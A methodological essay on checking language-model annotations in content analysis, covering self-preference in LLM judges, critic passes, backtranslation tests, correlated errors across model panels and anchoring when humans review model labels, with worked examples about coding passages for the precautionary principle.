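*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of what earlier studies called self-preference was weak judging. Those studies counted how often a judge model voted for its own answer when that answer was wrong. But a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and if it guesses, it will choose its own answer about half the time.

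To measure self-preference, Roytburg and colleagues used a control that replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 50% of the time and for the other model's 45% of the time, only the extra 5 percentage points are self-preference. When they reran four earlier studies with this control, it accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

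That average combines very different results. Some reductions were more than 100%, meaning the judge was less likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's, and these offset cases where a large bias remained. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen2.5 72B by 19. These models are now old, but larger models kept more of the bias, which fits what Yang and colleagues found with newer ones.

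In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 prewritten sentences, 30 times over. All ten then rated every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made it. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. After the team adjusted for selection quality and judge severity, a gap of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

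A second analysis kept all ten judges, allowed the effect to differ between them, and also found no significant average self-preference. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on excluding judges after seeing their scores, which could look like a convenient choice. The effect varied considerably between judges, so an average near zero doesn't show that any particular model is free of self-preference.

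In the second experiment, the judges were told, truthfully or not, that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". They scored selections described as their own 0.43 points higher on average, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed a difference in this direction. The effect also appeared with research proposals. Judges scored proposals described as their own about 0.2 points out of 10 higher overall, but slightly lower for feasibility.

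These findings are compatible. Weak judging explains much of the self-preference in earlier studies, but some models still have a real bias. A statement about authorship can also change scores, even when the judge would not otherwise favour its own work.

### From judging prose to checking labels

A model checking labels has little to recognise as its own, because a bare label such as "present" looks the same whether a model or a person assigned it. Chae and colleagues' experiment involved choosing from a fixed list, which is much closer to labelling than writing an essay is. Their blind result suggests that self-preference should be small on average when the checker sees only the passage, the codebook and the label.

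The researcher can easily reintroduce information about who assigned a label, though. Asking for the check in the same conversation shows the model that the label was its own, as does a prompt that begins "Review your earlier label". Codebook definitions and written reasons for a label may also have a recognisable style. She should run the check in a fresh session and leave out who assigned the label. To see whether authorship matters for her model, she could have it check the same 100 labels twice, presented once as its own and once as another coder's, and count how many verdicts change.

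Self-confirmation would continue even without self-preference. Suppose the model wrongly marks 450 passages as "present" and misreads 80% of them the same way when it checks them. It would approve 360 wrong labels. It would approve the same labels if someone else had assigned them, so a test for self-preference would not detect the problem.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. If the same model and prompt rated both months, the low February figure is some evidence that the rater did not credit Claude too freely, because it could have wrongly credited Claude with at most about 1% of that month's work. If the rating model changed, part of the rise could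 come from the new rater.

The estimate also depends on what "led" means. A rater might count writing most of the code as leading the work. Anyone using the figure as evidence would want to see how people rated a sample of the same work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier internal test that did include a human comparison. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about what to do next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That test cannot validate the 26% figure, because choosing a good next step is only part of leading a project.

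### A second pass by a critic

One remedy is to have a model re-examine its labels with instructions to look for particular mistakes. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, using about 3,000 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, discussed whether projects were succeeding. GPT-4o coded each email for six themes and gave a reason for each label. It had done well on a test set, but one of the researchers audited 60 positive labels per theme from the full run and found that between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the theme.

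The audit found two common errors. Sometimes the model ignored part of the definition, for example by coding an email for the quality of mentoring when the writer only mentioned being a mentor. In other cases, it coded an email for a criterion when the writer was debating whether the criterion should count rather than using it to assess a project. The second error closely resembles marking the precautionary principle as "present" in a passage that only discusses it.

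The researchers described these errors in a new prompt and had the same model review the positive labels for the four worst themes. For each label, the model read the email, the theme's definition and the original reason for the label, then kept or removed it. It caught between 58% and 84% of the wrong labels. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentoring and from 0.52 to 0.69 for technical and market appeal, but by only 0.04 and 0.05 for the other two themes.

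These gains may be somewhat overstated. Dunivin and colleagues used the same audited labels to identify the errors and test the critic, and used them again in the final evaluation. They also tightened the coding rules after the audit, so they scored the first pass against a rule it had not been given. Adding that rule to the first prompt might have achieved part of the improvement without a critic.

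The critic also removed correct labels. For mentoring, the reported rates imply that it rejected about 7 of the 28 correct labels in the audit. Because it reviewed only positive labels, it could not find cases the first pass had missed.

Suppose a critic reviews the 1,400 "present" labels from the earlier model, which had 95% sensitivity and specificity. If the critic removes 75% of the 450 wrong labels and 6% of the 950 correct ones, about the rates for technical and market appeal, the results change as follows.

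| | Before the critic | After the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "present" labels | 950 | 893 |
| Wrong "present" labels | 450 | 113 |
| Share of "present" labels that are right | 68% | 89% |
| True cases missed | 50 | 107 |
| Estimated share of passages | 14.0% | 10.1% |

The "present" labels are much more reliable. The estimated share is almost exactly right, but only because 113 wrong labels happen to nearly balance 107 missed cases, and a different critic might overshoot. If the researcher cares about missed cases, she also needs to review a sample of the "absent" labels.

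A critic can improve labels when people have already identified and described the errors. Its approval is weak evidence that a label is right, because it may repeat the misreading that produced the label. Its approval also doesn't test the codebook, because the critic judges each label by the codebook's definition.

### Rebuilding the text from its label

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) proposes a test that needs no human labels. If a label captures something important about a text, a model given only the label and a broad description should be able to write similar texts. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers check a fitted model by comparing its predictions with the data.

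Suppose a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report as "negative". It then writes 100 negative passages on the same topic, similar in style and length. An embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers, measures how similar the original is to these passages. To set the threshold, Hansen repeats the comparison with generated "negative" passages as substitutes for the original. The label fails if the original's similarity score is lower than those of 95% of the substitutes.

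The obvious objection is that the model is checking itself. Hansen therefore adds two conditions that must hold before a pass counts:

- **Backtranslation:** when the model reads the texts it wrote for a label, it must give them that label again, at least 90% of the time in her experiments.
- **Separation:** texts written for different labels must not be similar to each other.

She acknowledges that one error could still go undetected. A model might read positive texts as negative and negative texts as positive, then make the opposite swap when writing. She considers this very unlikely, and for sentiment she is probably right.

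A concept with a disputed boundary is more vulnerable, because no swap is needed. The model whose codebook counts any passage that "invokes" the precautionary principle applies the label "present" to a passage that rejects the principle. When asked to write "present" passages, it produces texts that discuss the principle, some of them critical, and labels them "present" when it reads them back. Its "absent" passages do not discuss the principle, so the two groups look different. The original passage resembles the first group, so the wrong label passes the check. The researcher needs to find the mistaken definition, but the check misses it because the model used that definition for both reading and writing.

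The separation test also seems too easy to pass. As Hansen describes it, the threshold comes from generating more texts for the same two labels and comparing them again, so a pair of labels with very similar texts would get a high threshold and could still pass. On a five-level sentiment scale, texts written as "negative" and "mostly negative" for the bank report had an average similarity of 0.639. The original passage's similarity to the "negative" texts was lower, at 0.620, yet both the separation test and the final test passed.

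The backtranslation test is more useful. The model wrote "mostly negative" texts in the style of a news article and a Reddit comment, then gave them the same label only 7% and 5% of the time, respectively. This shows, without any human labels, that the model could not distinguish "mostly negative" from the neighbouring categories. The full procedure also rejected a clearly wrong label, in which the model had described the bank passage as discussing investments.

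In a larger trial on sentences from financial news, the procedure passed between 68% and 82% of the model's labels, while 65% to 92% of them matched human labels. Some labels passed although people had disagreed with them, mostly where people had called a sentence neutral and the model had called it positive. Hansen suggests that the model had noticed effects on share prices that people missed. That may be true, but the procedure can't distinguish a model that reads better than people from one that consistently misunderstands "neutral". The prompt for writing new sentences also included the original sentence as a guide to style and topic, which would make the new sentences more similar to the original whatever the label.

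The researcher can do the most informative part of this method with little effort. She can have the model write 50 passages that it would label "present" and 50 close cases that it would label "absent", then label all 100 in a fresh session. If many labels change, the model cannot apply the distinction reliably. If none do, she should read the passages herself. A "present" example in which a minister ridicules the precautionary principle would show her that the definition is wrong, even if the model labels it the same way every time.

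## What a second model adds

A second model did not write the researcher's codebook or assign her first labels, so it may catch mistakes that the first model repeats when it checks its own work. With three models, she can take a majority vote, so one model's mistake changes the final label only if another model makes it too.

Suppose each of three models has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent. At least two of them will be right about a given passage 99.3% of the time (0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05), so a majority vote would find 993 of the 1,000 passages that state the precautionary principle and wrongly mark 65 of the other 9,000. A single model would find 950 and wrongly mark 450.

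Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, generalises this. If voters err independently and each is right more often than not, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows. But language models are trained on similar data and, in this project, use the same codebook, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

### The effective number of raters

To measure correlated errors, a researcher can write 1 for every item a model gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right, then correlate the lists of two models. A correlation of 0 means that the models are wrong together only as often as chance would produce, and 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, averages this correlation over all pairs of models and puts it into a formula from survey sampling:

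effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the mean correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each rater's errors have variance v, the average of k independent raters has error variance v / k. If the errors of every pair correlate at r, the variance is v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. The effective number is how many independent raters would give the same variance.

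On the main dataset, Kohli measured a mean correlation of 0.391. At that correlation, two models are equivalent to 2 / 1.391 = 1.44 independent raters, and nine are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

| Models | Effective number at r = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

No matter how many models with this correlation are used, they would be equivalent to fewer than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent models.

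### Nine models and about two votes

Kohli's nine models came from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of these, MNLI and SNLI, the rater decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the rater picks the better of two explanations for an event. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

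| Dataset | Majority vote of nine | Best single model | Predicted vote if errors were independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main dataset) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |

The vote was no better than the best model on MNLI and clearly worse on the other two. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of voting, because nobody can identify the best model without labelled items. The nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the vote still beat a randomly picked model by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

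All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. When at least one model disagreed, the majority label was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore informative, but 29 of the unanimous labels (about one in eleven) were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous labels would be wrong.

Some of these errors are debatable. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, and 36 of those were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the same wrong answer as the panel. But the models' errors were also correlated on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, with an effective number of 2.67.

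Kohli also tried to make the models more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the vote's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the vote toward the more accurate models raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

### Shared mistakes or difficult items?

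Correlated errors do not prove that the models share a bias, because raters with nothing else in common will still tend to be wrong together on hard items. In a larger study, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 mostly newer models from ten companies label the same three kinds of item. All 32 were wrong on 38 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors were independent, far fewer than one such item would be expected. Li and colleagues caution that differences in difficulty could also cluster errors this way, so the result does not identify the cause.

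Kohli's estimate for human raters suggests how large the effect of difficulty can be. Panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters. Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten of the 100 labels available for each item. This mixes different people's labels and leaves difficulty as the only source of correlation. On these datasets, raters with no shared habits would therefore still be equivalent to only about half as many independent raters.

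When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the mean correlation between models' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Difficulty for people therefore explains only a small part of the correlation. However, this test would not account for any items that are hard for models but easy for people.

In the larger study, a majority vote of 32 models beat the best single model on only one of three datasets. The models' effective numbers on those datasets were 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00. A similar panel had an effective number of 1.68 when labelling 1,000 real online comments as toxic or not, which is the closest of the four tasks to labelling passages for a concept.

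The effective number also depends on the purpose. Li and colleagues asked how well the panel's votes reproduced the spread of human opinion, for example that 60% of people chose one label and 30% another. For that purpose, the 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human labels per item. The effective number was higher, 4.2 to 6.5, when it measured how varied the models' departures from human opinion were. A researcher who reports an effective number should therefore say what it measures.

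*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On another, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Part of the excess could come from wrong answers that would tempt anyone, or from mistakes in the answer key. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, so this problem may not go away as models improve.

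With only two labels, models that are both wrong about a passage always agree, so the researcher needs to know how often this happens. Kim and colleagues also show why she should not use one model's labels as the answer key for another. Doing so generally overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one used as the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

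### How many mistakes a second model exposes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

false agreement = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and r is the correlation between those errors. The first term is the share of false claims both models would accept if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra share due to correlation.

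Two models with a specificity of 95% each have a false-positive share of 0.05. If r is 0.391, false agreement is 0.0025 + 0.391 × 0.0475 = 0.021. Both models would then wrongly mark the same 190 of the 9,000 passages that do not state the principle, compared with 22 if their errors were independent. The middle row of this table also assumes the same correlation for missed cases.

| Relation between the models' errors | Both mark "present" | Share of those that are right | Passages on which they disagree | First model's 500 errors exposed |
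|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 925 | 98% | 950 | 475 |
| Correlated at 0.391 | 1,111 | 83% | 579 | 289 |
| Identical | 1,400 | 68% | 0 | 0 |

A second model is still useful here, even though its errors are partly correlated with the first model's. It raises the share of "present" labels that are right from 68% to 83%. If people read the 579 passages on which the models disagree, they can correct 289 of the first model's 500 errors. They will miss the other 211 because both models made them.

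Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets of true and false claims. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. Some of the models were very small, and all answered without reasoning first, so current commercial models may do better.

The study also detects some shared errors without human labels. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Exactly one of the two is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. The share of pairs where this happens is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement.

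This minimum can be much too low. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and look just like correct ones. After the same adjustment, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset.

The researcher could ask each model, in separate sessions, whether a passage asserts the precautionary principle and whether it fails to assert it. If both models answered yes to both questions, they would share an error. The test would not detect the error if both models treated a rejection of the principle as an assertion of it, because each would answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

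### When models disagree widely

Camuffo and colleagues asked six AI models to judge, from an investor's viewpoint, which of two business models was more likely to succeed. They concluded that the choice of AI model determined the outcome in 90% of annotations. The AI models gave the same answer 58.7% of the time, but the average kappa between them was only 0.026.

Both headline figures need care because they come from a single pair of business descriptions, which each model judged 20 times at temperature 1. The 90% seems to mean that at least one model disagreed with the rest in 18 of the 20 rounds. Random variation alone would produce much of that disagreement. If all six models had the same 85% chance of choosing business A, at least one would differ from the rest in 62% of rounds.

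The kappa is even less informative. Two models that each choose A 85% of the time will agree in about 74.5% of rounds. This is the agreement expected by chance, so their kappa will be close to 0 even though they have the same preference. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge that kappa is meant for distinct items and use it partly as an illustration.

The disagreement between particular models is much better evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A in all 20 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose B in 17. Sampling can't explain a difference that large, so these models must have judged the question differently. The prompt did not define success or specify what evidence should count, so each model had to supply its own standard.

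Five of the six models usually chose A, so a vote would have produced an answer, but it would not have settled what "more likely to succeed" means. Camuffo and colleagues recommend revisiting the concept or the scoring guide when models keep disagreeing. They also suggest Dawid–Skene, a statistical method that estimates each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement and weights its labels accordingly. This method can rate models as reliable because they make the same errors. On MNLI, Kohli found that it was right 70.7% of the time, less often than a simple majority vote.

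Disagreement between two models supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. If they disagree on 20% of passages and every passage has one right label, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so at least one model is wrong on 10% or more. Some of the passages may be ambiguous, however. Agreement doesn't set a minimum error rate, because two models can agree on every passage and have any level of accuracy.

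The direction of the disagreements can help to explain them. Suppose one model marks 1,400 passages as "present", another marks 1,000, and nearly all of the 1,000 are among the 1,400. The first model probably applies the concept more broadly, and the extra passages may all be of one kind, such as reports of someone else's view. The researcher should then clarify the codebook. If each model instead marks about 200 passages that the other does not, with no pattern among them, the disagreements are more likely to be scattered mistakes, which people can settle one by one.

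Agreement between two models deserves the least weight when a shared source led both to the same answer. They might have used the same codebook, with "invokes" mistakenly in place of "asserts", or have been trained on the same textbook. The model described earlier recites the published view 90% of the time, and its approval raises the probability that a published division is sound from 50% to 51%. Approval from a second model of the same kind would raise it to only 53%, even if the two recited independently of each other.

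### What agreement with ContentBench shows

Some researchers use agreement between models to create the reference labels. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) does this for ContentBench, a test of how well cheap models code short texts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,000 posts about academic research. Those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then sorted each post into one of five categories: sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a statement about procedure. A post entered the test only if all three models gave it the same label. Haman then read every post with its label to look for obvious mistakes.

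Of the 59 models tested, the best cheap ones matched 97% to almost 100% of these labels, which is good evidence that they can reproduce larger models' judgement on clear examples. The test is not trivial, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, matched 79.6% of the labels on the balanced half of the posts. The other half contained only sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had got wrong, and one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, matched 4% of the labels on those posts.

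High agreement does not show that the cheap models would match human coders on ordinary texts, because a model wrote each post to be easy for people to interpret and, in the balanced half, to fit a chosen category. The three models agreed on 500 of the 518 candidates for that half. Real posts often mix praise with criticism or depend on an earlier conversation, and a unanimity rule would discard many of the passages that coders find difficult.

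Unanimous labels can also be wrong, because all three models can make the same mistake, and a cheaper model that repeats it is then scored as correct. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a model that matched 99% of them could be right on at most 96% of the posts. Seven of the ten best models came from Google or OpenAI, whose models also wrote the posts and helped label them. This may have given them an advantage, although models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Meta also matched more than 98% of the labels.

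Haman's review reduces the risk of wrong labels, but it was not blind. A reader who sees "sarcastic critique" above a post may accept that label even if she would not have chosen it. Haman says that the review does not replace a normal test of agreement between coders and that the scores do not show that the models match trained human teams. A stronger test would have people label the same posts without seeing the models' answers, and include the posts on which the three models disagreed.

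### When a second model is worth its cost

A second model is cheap to run. At the prices Haman recorded in September 2025, most of the ten best models could label 50,000 short posts for one to three dollars. The main added work is having people review the disagreements, and if nobody will read them, the second set of labels adds much less.

A second model is worth adding if the researcher has time to read several hundred passages or wants to know whether her conclusion depends on the model she chose. Adding more models to a vote is harder to justify, since at Kohli's correlation, going from five models to nine adds only 0.23 of an independent rater.

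She can also use two models to save money. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested an arrangement in which a cheap model, Jev, labels everything and passes its least confident answers to a more expensive model. Jev can only choose from fixed answers. On seven of nine tasks, this arrangement could match the best language model for less than half its cost. But with similarly fast language models as the second stage, it never beat the best single model by more than 2.7 percentage points.

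The gain was small because the language models made many of the same mistakes as Jev, even though Jev has a different design. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of Jev's most confident wrong ratings and found that three language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the match would have been about 50%. The human raters had often disagreed with one another on these items. They may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, in which case every model was working from the same incomplete instructions.

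Whether two models come from different companies is also a weak guide to their independence. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to share more errors, but in Kohli's panel the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44. Gorbett and colleagues compared model families using simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular pair matters far more than whether its models come from different families.

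A better way to choose the second model is to count the errors it shares with the first. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 passages and the first model is wrong on 50 of them.

| Candidate | Its own errors | Errors shared with the first model | Disagreements to read | First model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 of 50 |
| C | 60 | 15 | 80 | 35 of 50 |

Candidate B is more accurate, but C exposes more of the first model's mistakes. In the full set of 10,000 passages, she would have about 800 to read with C, instead of 300 with B. If she has time to read 800, C is the better choice.

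Li and colleagues found something similar with panels of five or seven models. Replacing up to two of the most accurate models with ones ranked 15th or lower could raise the vote's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the models they removed had mostly duplicated the others. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller.

Counting shared errors takes a fairly large sample. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after 200 to 300 items, but the models in that study were wrong on about a third of the items. A model that is wrong on 5% of passages makes only ten errors in 200, too few to tell whether another model shares 30% or 60% of them. The count also depends on the human labels, and labelers who saw the first model's answers may have copied some of its mistakes.

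## Having people re-code a sample without seeing the model's labels

Researchers use the term "human review" for two designs. In one, a person sees each passage with the model's label and approves or changes it. In the other, called blind re-coding, a person labels the passage from the codebook without seeing any earlier label. The first design can remove many mistakes, but it is a poor way to measure how many there were, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

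### Why approval misses errors

Statistical agencies faced this problem when clerks turned written census answers into numerical codes. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes two ways of checking the codes for industry, occupation and other variables. A second clerk either saw the first clerk's code and decided whether it was right (dependent verification) or worked without seeing it (independent verification). The agency's rule of thumb was that dependent verification left about half of the wrong codes unchanged.

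To test this, three skilled coders separately re-coded a sample of forms from the 1965 census, and the agency treated their majority code as correct. In one part of the sample, dependent verification had reduced errors from 19 to 9 for relationship to the head of household, which was easy to code, but only from 80 to 53 for industry, which was much harder. Lyberg notes that these figures probably make verification look somewhat worse than it was, because some of the "wrong" codes matched the code chosen by one of the three skilled coders. Later experiments had similar results. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that coders who saw the first code missed at least half of the errors.

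Suppose a model mislabels 24 of 400 passages and a reviewer notices half of the mistakes. The researcher can correct 12 labels, which improves the data, but she will think the model's error rate is 3% when it is 6%.

Reviewers also find some errors much more easily than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the figures that broke the definitions in their instructions. Everyone saw a suggested figure, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of anchoring from the difficulty of the rules. But a label that ignores an exclusion in the codebook is the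 same kind of error, and a reviewer may well approve it.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants did not help, and people with favourable views of AI missed more errors. When participants had to enter the correct figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. Reviewers might likewise reject fewer labels, right or wrong, if they have to give a reason only when they reject one.

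### How suggestions changed people's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared people who saw a model's suggestions with people who did not. In their pre-registered experiment, 410 online workers produced over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The codebook had 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for an influence on health decisions. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

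The control group saw no suggestions. In the other three conditions, people saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the answer form. Schroeder and colleagues also tested the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 quotes from discussions in Boston.

People took longer with the suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York quote without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's and 91 seconds with Llama's. Those with suggestions also had to rate the suggestions' helpfulness, which may explain the extra time. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as the control group.

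Their labels moved towards the model's. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, even when people knew that the suggestions came from AI. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% in the control group to 38% with highlighted options. Both groups had the same codebook, but a researcher might mistake the higher agreement for evidence that the codebook was clear.

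This could also change a study's findings. The control group gave the label "Basing decisions on data", for people who considered evidence when deciding about vaccination, to only four quotes. The group that saw GPT-4's plain list gave it to 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels to measure GPT-4's performance. Their measure was F1, whose formula uses sensitivity, S, and the share of positive labels that are right, P:

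F1 = 2 × S × P / (S + P)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both S and P are high. The table gives GPT-4's F1 for some of the New York labels.

| Label | Judged against people without suggestions | Judged against people who saw GPT-4's list |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
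| Mistrust or scepticism | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The largest increase was 0.56, for health education and support. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the whole increase came from the human labels. Suppose a model marks 50 passages as "present" and blind coders agree with 20 of those labels. If coders who can see the labels accept another 15, the share counted as right rises from 40% to 70%, although the model is no better.

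GPT-4's suggestions may have improved some of the labels. The task was subjective, the workers had shown low to medium agreement in an earlier test, and it is easy to overlook one of 20 options. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels for the same quotes to settle this. But even if the assisted labels were better, checking GPT-4 against them would be self-confirmation rather than an independent test, because GPT-4 had helped to produce them.

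### Anchoring among experts

Schroeder and colleagues warn that online workers may be especially easy to influence, but an earlier experiment found anchoring among experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign 20 topics to paragraphs in interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's labels visible. Their average kappa with GPT-4 was 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its labels. Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4's sensitivity rose from 58% to 80%, and the share of its labels that matched the experts' rose from 44% to 71%.

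Kappa was higher for all four experts when they had suggestions, but the increase ranged from 0.03 to 0.55. Each expert also worked on different transcripts in the two conditions, so the experiment is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Unlike Schroeder and colleagues, Choi and colleagues found a large gain in speed, from 96 to 225 words per minute. That average comes from only three experts, because the fourth was interrupted, and their individual gains were 18%, 133% and 280%. Suggestions may save more time on long transcripts than on short quotes. Some of the gain could also come from reading less carefully, which would make the experts' coding a weaker test of the model.

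Anchoring can also affect the codebook. In an earlier stage of the same study, two of the four experts received GPT-4's list of topics before writing their own. They mostly merged or removed its topics instead of adding new ones. The final list, which all four agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed.

### Showing the model's labels afterwards

A project can use the model's labels without letting them influence people's first judgements. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo labelled short sentences for what they implied about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. The annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgements. A senior expert then reviewed a random selection and some of the cases where the model and the annotator disagreed. The annotator's label stayed unless there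 was clear evidence for changing it.

The project had only one main annotator for each language, so it could not measure agreement between coders. It also deliberately chose difficult sentences, including about twice as many on which the model had disagreed with older human labels as on which it had agreed. The best model's F1 for the label "child" was only 0.44 on these sentences, compared with above 0.7 on the larger set they came from, where many sentences still had their older labels. Researchers can use a sample like this to find the model's mistakes, but not to estimate how often it makes them.

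For many attributes, the older human labels missed about half of the cases that the new labels identified. The difficult sample and the revised codebook both inflate that figure, but blind coders do overlook cases, which is one reason to use more than one coder.

*RITE* (2026) tests how AI systems for online shopping handle incorrect data. Six university participants judged whether the AI had solved the user's task in 100 cases, with three people on each case, before seeing an automatic judge's verdicts. Their majority verdict matched the judge's in 76 cases, with a kappa of 0.32. After locking their answers, the software showed them the judge's verdict and reasons and asked whether they agreed. They then accepted the judge's verdict in 84% of their individual responses.

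These percentages are not directly comparable, because one is based on majority verdicts and the other on individual responses. The team treated only the blind stage as its main validation, since the reasons could have persuaded people. In 22 of the 24 disagreements in the blind stage, people accepted an answer that the judge had rejected, apparently because the judge applied a stricter standard for evidence.

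### Blind re-coding, step by step

For the 10,000 passages about the precautionary principle, the researcher could proceed in this order:

1. **Freeze the codebook.** Give the coders the same definitions, exclusions and examples that the model had. Otherwise, a difference in instructions will look like a mistake by the model.
2. **Draw the sample.** Choose passages at random from the full set, and record each passage's chance of selection. Leave out any that helped her revise the prompt.
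3. **Hide the model's work.** Remove its labels, explanations, confidence scores and highlighting. Shuffle the passages so that their order reveals nothing.
4. **Use two coders.** Each should label every passage in a separate file, without discussing it with the other.
5. **Measure their agreement.** Do this before they talk about any of the passages.
6. **Settle their differences.** A third person can decide the disputed cases, still without the model's labels. The result is the set of reference labels, which she then locks.
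7. **Compare the reference labels with the model's.**

Suppose two coders each mark 40 of 400 passages as "present", and 33 of these are the same. They then disagree on 14 passages, and kappa is 0.81. If kappa is much lower, the codebook probably has a gap. After revising it, the researcher needs to run the model again and have people code a fresh sample.

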